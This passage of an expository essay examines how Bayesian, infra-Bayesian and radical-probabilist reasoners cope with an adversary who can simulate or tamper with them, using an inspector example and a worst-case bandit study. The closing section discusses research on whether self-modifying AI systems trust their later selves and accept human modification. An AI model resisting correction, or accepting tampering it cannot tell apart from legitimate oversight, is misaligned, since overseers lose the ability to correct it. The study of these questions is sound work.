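The economist George Akerlof introduced that model to explain how hidden defects can destroy a market. Suppose a good used car is worth $10,000 to buyers and a bad one $2,000, and owners of good cars want at least $8,000. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they offer the average value. If 10% of the cars are bad, they offer $9,200 and everyone trades. If half are bad, they offer $6,000, the owners of good cars withdraw, and only bad cars remain. The buyers expect sellers to cheat and account for this using ordinary probabilities.

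Habryka answered that Bayesian theory assumes realizability, and that a reasoner can't form a hypothesis about what a smarter adversary will do. This argument is too broad as stated, because a novice can be confident that a grandmaster will beat her at chess without foreseeing a single move. But a stricter version does hold when the adversary can simulate the reasoner.

Suppose the inspector calculates each day how probable a positive reading is, and the adversary can run the same calculation. If her answer is 0.5 or more, he makes the display read negative, and otherwise he makes it read positive. She therefore never gives more than 0.5 to what she sees next, so after n days

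$$P(\text{all the readings so far}) \le 2^{-n}.$$

Suppose one of her hypotheses predicted every reading correctly, and she initially gave it a probability of one in a billion. She would then have to give the whole run a probability of at least one in a billion, however long it was. After thirty days the two requirements contradict each other. So she must have given zero probability to every hypothesis that predicts him exactly, although his policy takes one sentence to describe.

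The Bayesian's best reply is that she wants to know about the batch and doesn't need to predict the display. As before, if she gives probability s to an adversary who would imitate a contaminated batch, no readings can multiply her odds of contamination by more than 1/s. This cap follows from her probabilities alone, so it holds however clever the adversary is and even if none of her hypotheses describes him correctly.

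Richard's later comments suggest where this protection ends. He considers the lemons market atypical because buyers know which fact the sellers are hiding. In a typical case, the adversary has also influenced what you know about his methods. In an example from Habryka's post, the used-car salesman also runs the inspection business and the agency that certifies its inspectors. An adversary who knows that the inspector distrusts the display could leave it alone and swap the labels on the batches.

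Habryka thought that a smarter adversary with many possible points of attack was enough to explain the difficulty. Richard replied that defending a long border is different from not knowing where the border is. This seems right, and it means the Bayesian reply works only when the reasoner can name the claim she wants to protect and the ways an adversary might attack it. She could add the hypothesis "something else is wrong", but she can't use it until she decides how probable each observation would be if it were true.

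### Planning for the worst case

Richard wanted a theory of Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that one has no basis for putting into probabilities. Infra-Bayesianism is one such theory. Its reasoner considers a set Ψ of possible evaluations, without saying how likely each is, and values a policy by the lowest of them:

$$\underline{E}_\Psi[f] = \inf_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\,\in\,\Psi} \big(\lambda\,E_\mu[f] + b\big).$$

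f is the reward, μ is an ordinary probability distribution over what might happen, λ is a weight, and b is a fixed amount. She chooses the policy whose minimum is highest. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the value she would have got in them is added to b, which keeps her later choices consistent with her earlier plans. If Ψ has only one member, she is an ordinary Bayesian. At the start, when λ is 1 and b is 0, her expected reward is at least the minimum as long as the true process is in the set.

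Suppose the inspector can release or quarantine a batch, with the same payoffs as before. Quarantining after a positive reading still gains her $1.60 a batch on average if the test works, but loses her $4 if someone has rigged it to always read positive. If both possibilities are in her set, she ignores the test and releases everything. A Bayesian inspector would use the test unless she thought the probability of tampering was above 2/7.

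The worst-case inspector therefore gives up the same $1.60 whether tampering is rare or common, and Richard complains that there is no good way to make the inspector less suspicious. One known method, the Hurwicz criterion, takes a weighted average of the worst and best outcomes. If there are only two possibilities, this is the same as giving tampering a probability, and if there are more, it ignores the outcomes between the worst and the best.

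In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks in a simulation. An agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also has some chance of losing 1,000. Regret is the agent's expected shortfall in reward compared with a player who knows everything about the world. The Bayesian agents below always choose the option that currently looks best.

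| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Worst-case | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The third row shows what an adversary could do by changing a Bayesian's prior from 99% to 1%. The worst-case agent has no such probability to change, but the adversary could delete the risky worlds from its set, and it would then behave like a Bayesian who gave them zero probability. If he replaced the minimum in its rule with a maximum, it would plan for the best case. The guarantee covers neither change, and Richard adds that it also fails if the adversary does something the reasoner never thought of.

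In another of their tests, the worst-case agent doesn't learn. It knows only that one arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities may change at every step. It always chooses the second arm, even if the first keeps paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could be making the first arm attractive to lure the agent. Their program handles only small problems without lasting states, and they acknowledge that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

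### Trusting a self that may have changed

The inspector can't use any of these theories to decide whether to trust a belief that she can't trace to any evidence. Richard Jeffrey, who devised the rule for updating on uncertain evidence, held a broader view he called radical probabilism. According to *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022), radical probabilists deny both that learning has an ideal, unbiased starting point and that a change of belief is justified only if it comes from learning something for certain.

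This suits imperfect reasoners, who often change their minds after a glimpse or some further thought. But it makes tampering harder to recognise. A drug that raises the inspector's credence from 0.2 to 0.9 without altering her table of error rates changes her beliefs exactly as a Jeffrey update on uncertain evidence might. The view by itself sets no limit on the damage from manipulated evidence, priors or rules. If there is no ideal starting point, repairing her prior can only mean restoring one she had when she was trustworthy.

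In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask instead when a reasoner would not want to modify her later self. They say that one self trusts another if, given the opportunity to make any of a specified range of modifications to the other, it wouldn't prefer to make one. The paper is mainly about AI systems that might rewrite themselves, but the definition applies to any reasoner. The paper's theorems concern updateless decision theory, under which a reasoner takes the action that, judging by her prior, she would have wanted to commit to in advance.

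One version of the theory picks a complete plan for every situation at once. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, such a reasoner never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying herself. But a reasoner who has already chosen all her future actions hardly needs to trust anyone. The more interesting theorem covers a version that decides one action at a time, without knowing what it will do later. It also never strictly prefers to modify itself, under five assumptions:

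- Each modification changes only one of its responses and can't force further modifications.
- Modifying a response is worth the same as behaving identically from the outside and having that response anyway.
- It knows that it will choose by this decision rule, though not what it will choose.
- It expects the best choice in one situation, taken alone, to remain best when combined with its best choice in another.
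- It expects to do at least as well by following the rule for the best joint choice as it could by knowing that choice now.

The fourth assumption excludes failures of coordination. Suppose the reasoner must press a red or green button twice, and forgets the first press before making the second. She earns $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If she expects to press red the other time, she will press red this time too, and she would gain by modifying herself. Demski and colleagues consider the last assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

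Under these assumptions, an adversary can't show the inspector evidence that makes her strictly prefer taking a mind-altering drug, because she judges the choice by her prior. She could still be indifferent, and the theorem doesn't cover a drug he puts in her coffee. Judging by the prior is also risky for a reasoner with limited computing power. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so the commitments it would have made at the start are nearly arbitrary.

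Logical inductors also place strong trust in their own reasoning process, according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), and *Logical Induction* adds that they learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. But what they trust is the prices that a particular program will produce. If an adversary will replace that program tomorrow, the self-trust theorem gives no reason to trust the replacement's prices.

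The theorems about self-modification have a worse problem after tampering, because they hold for any prior. If a drug has raised the inspector's probability of contamination to 0.9 and she still meets the theorems' assumptions, she won't strictly prefer to change herself back. One aim Demski and colleagues set for future theorems is a reasoner that doesn't want to interfere when a human comes to modify it. An inspector like that would let a colleague give her the antidote, but unless she could tell the colleague from the adversary, she would also have let the adversary give her the drug.
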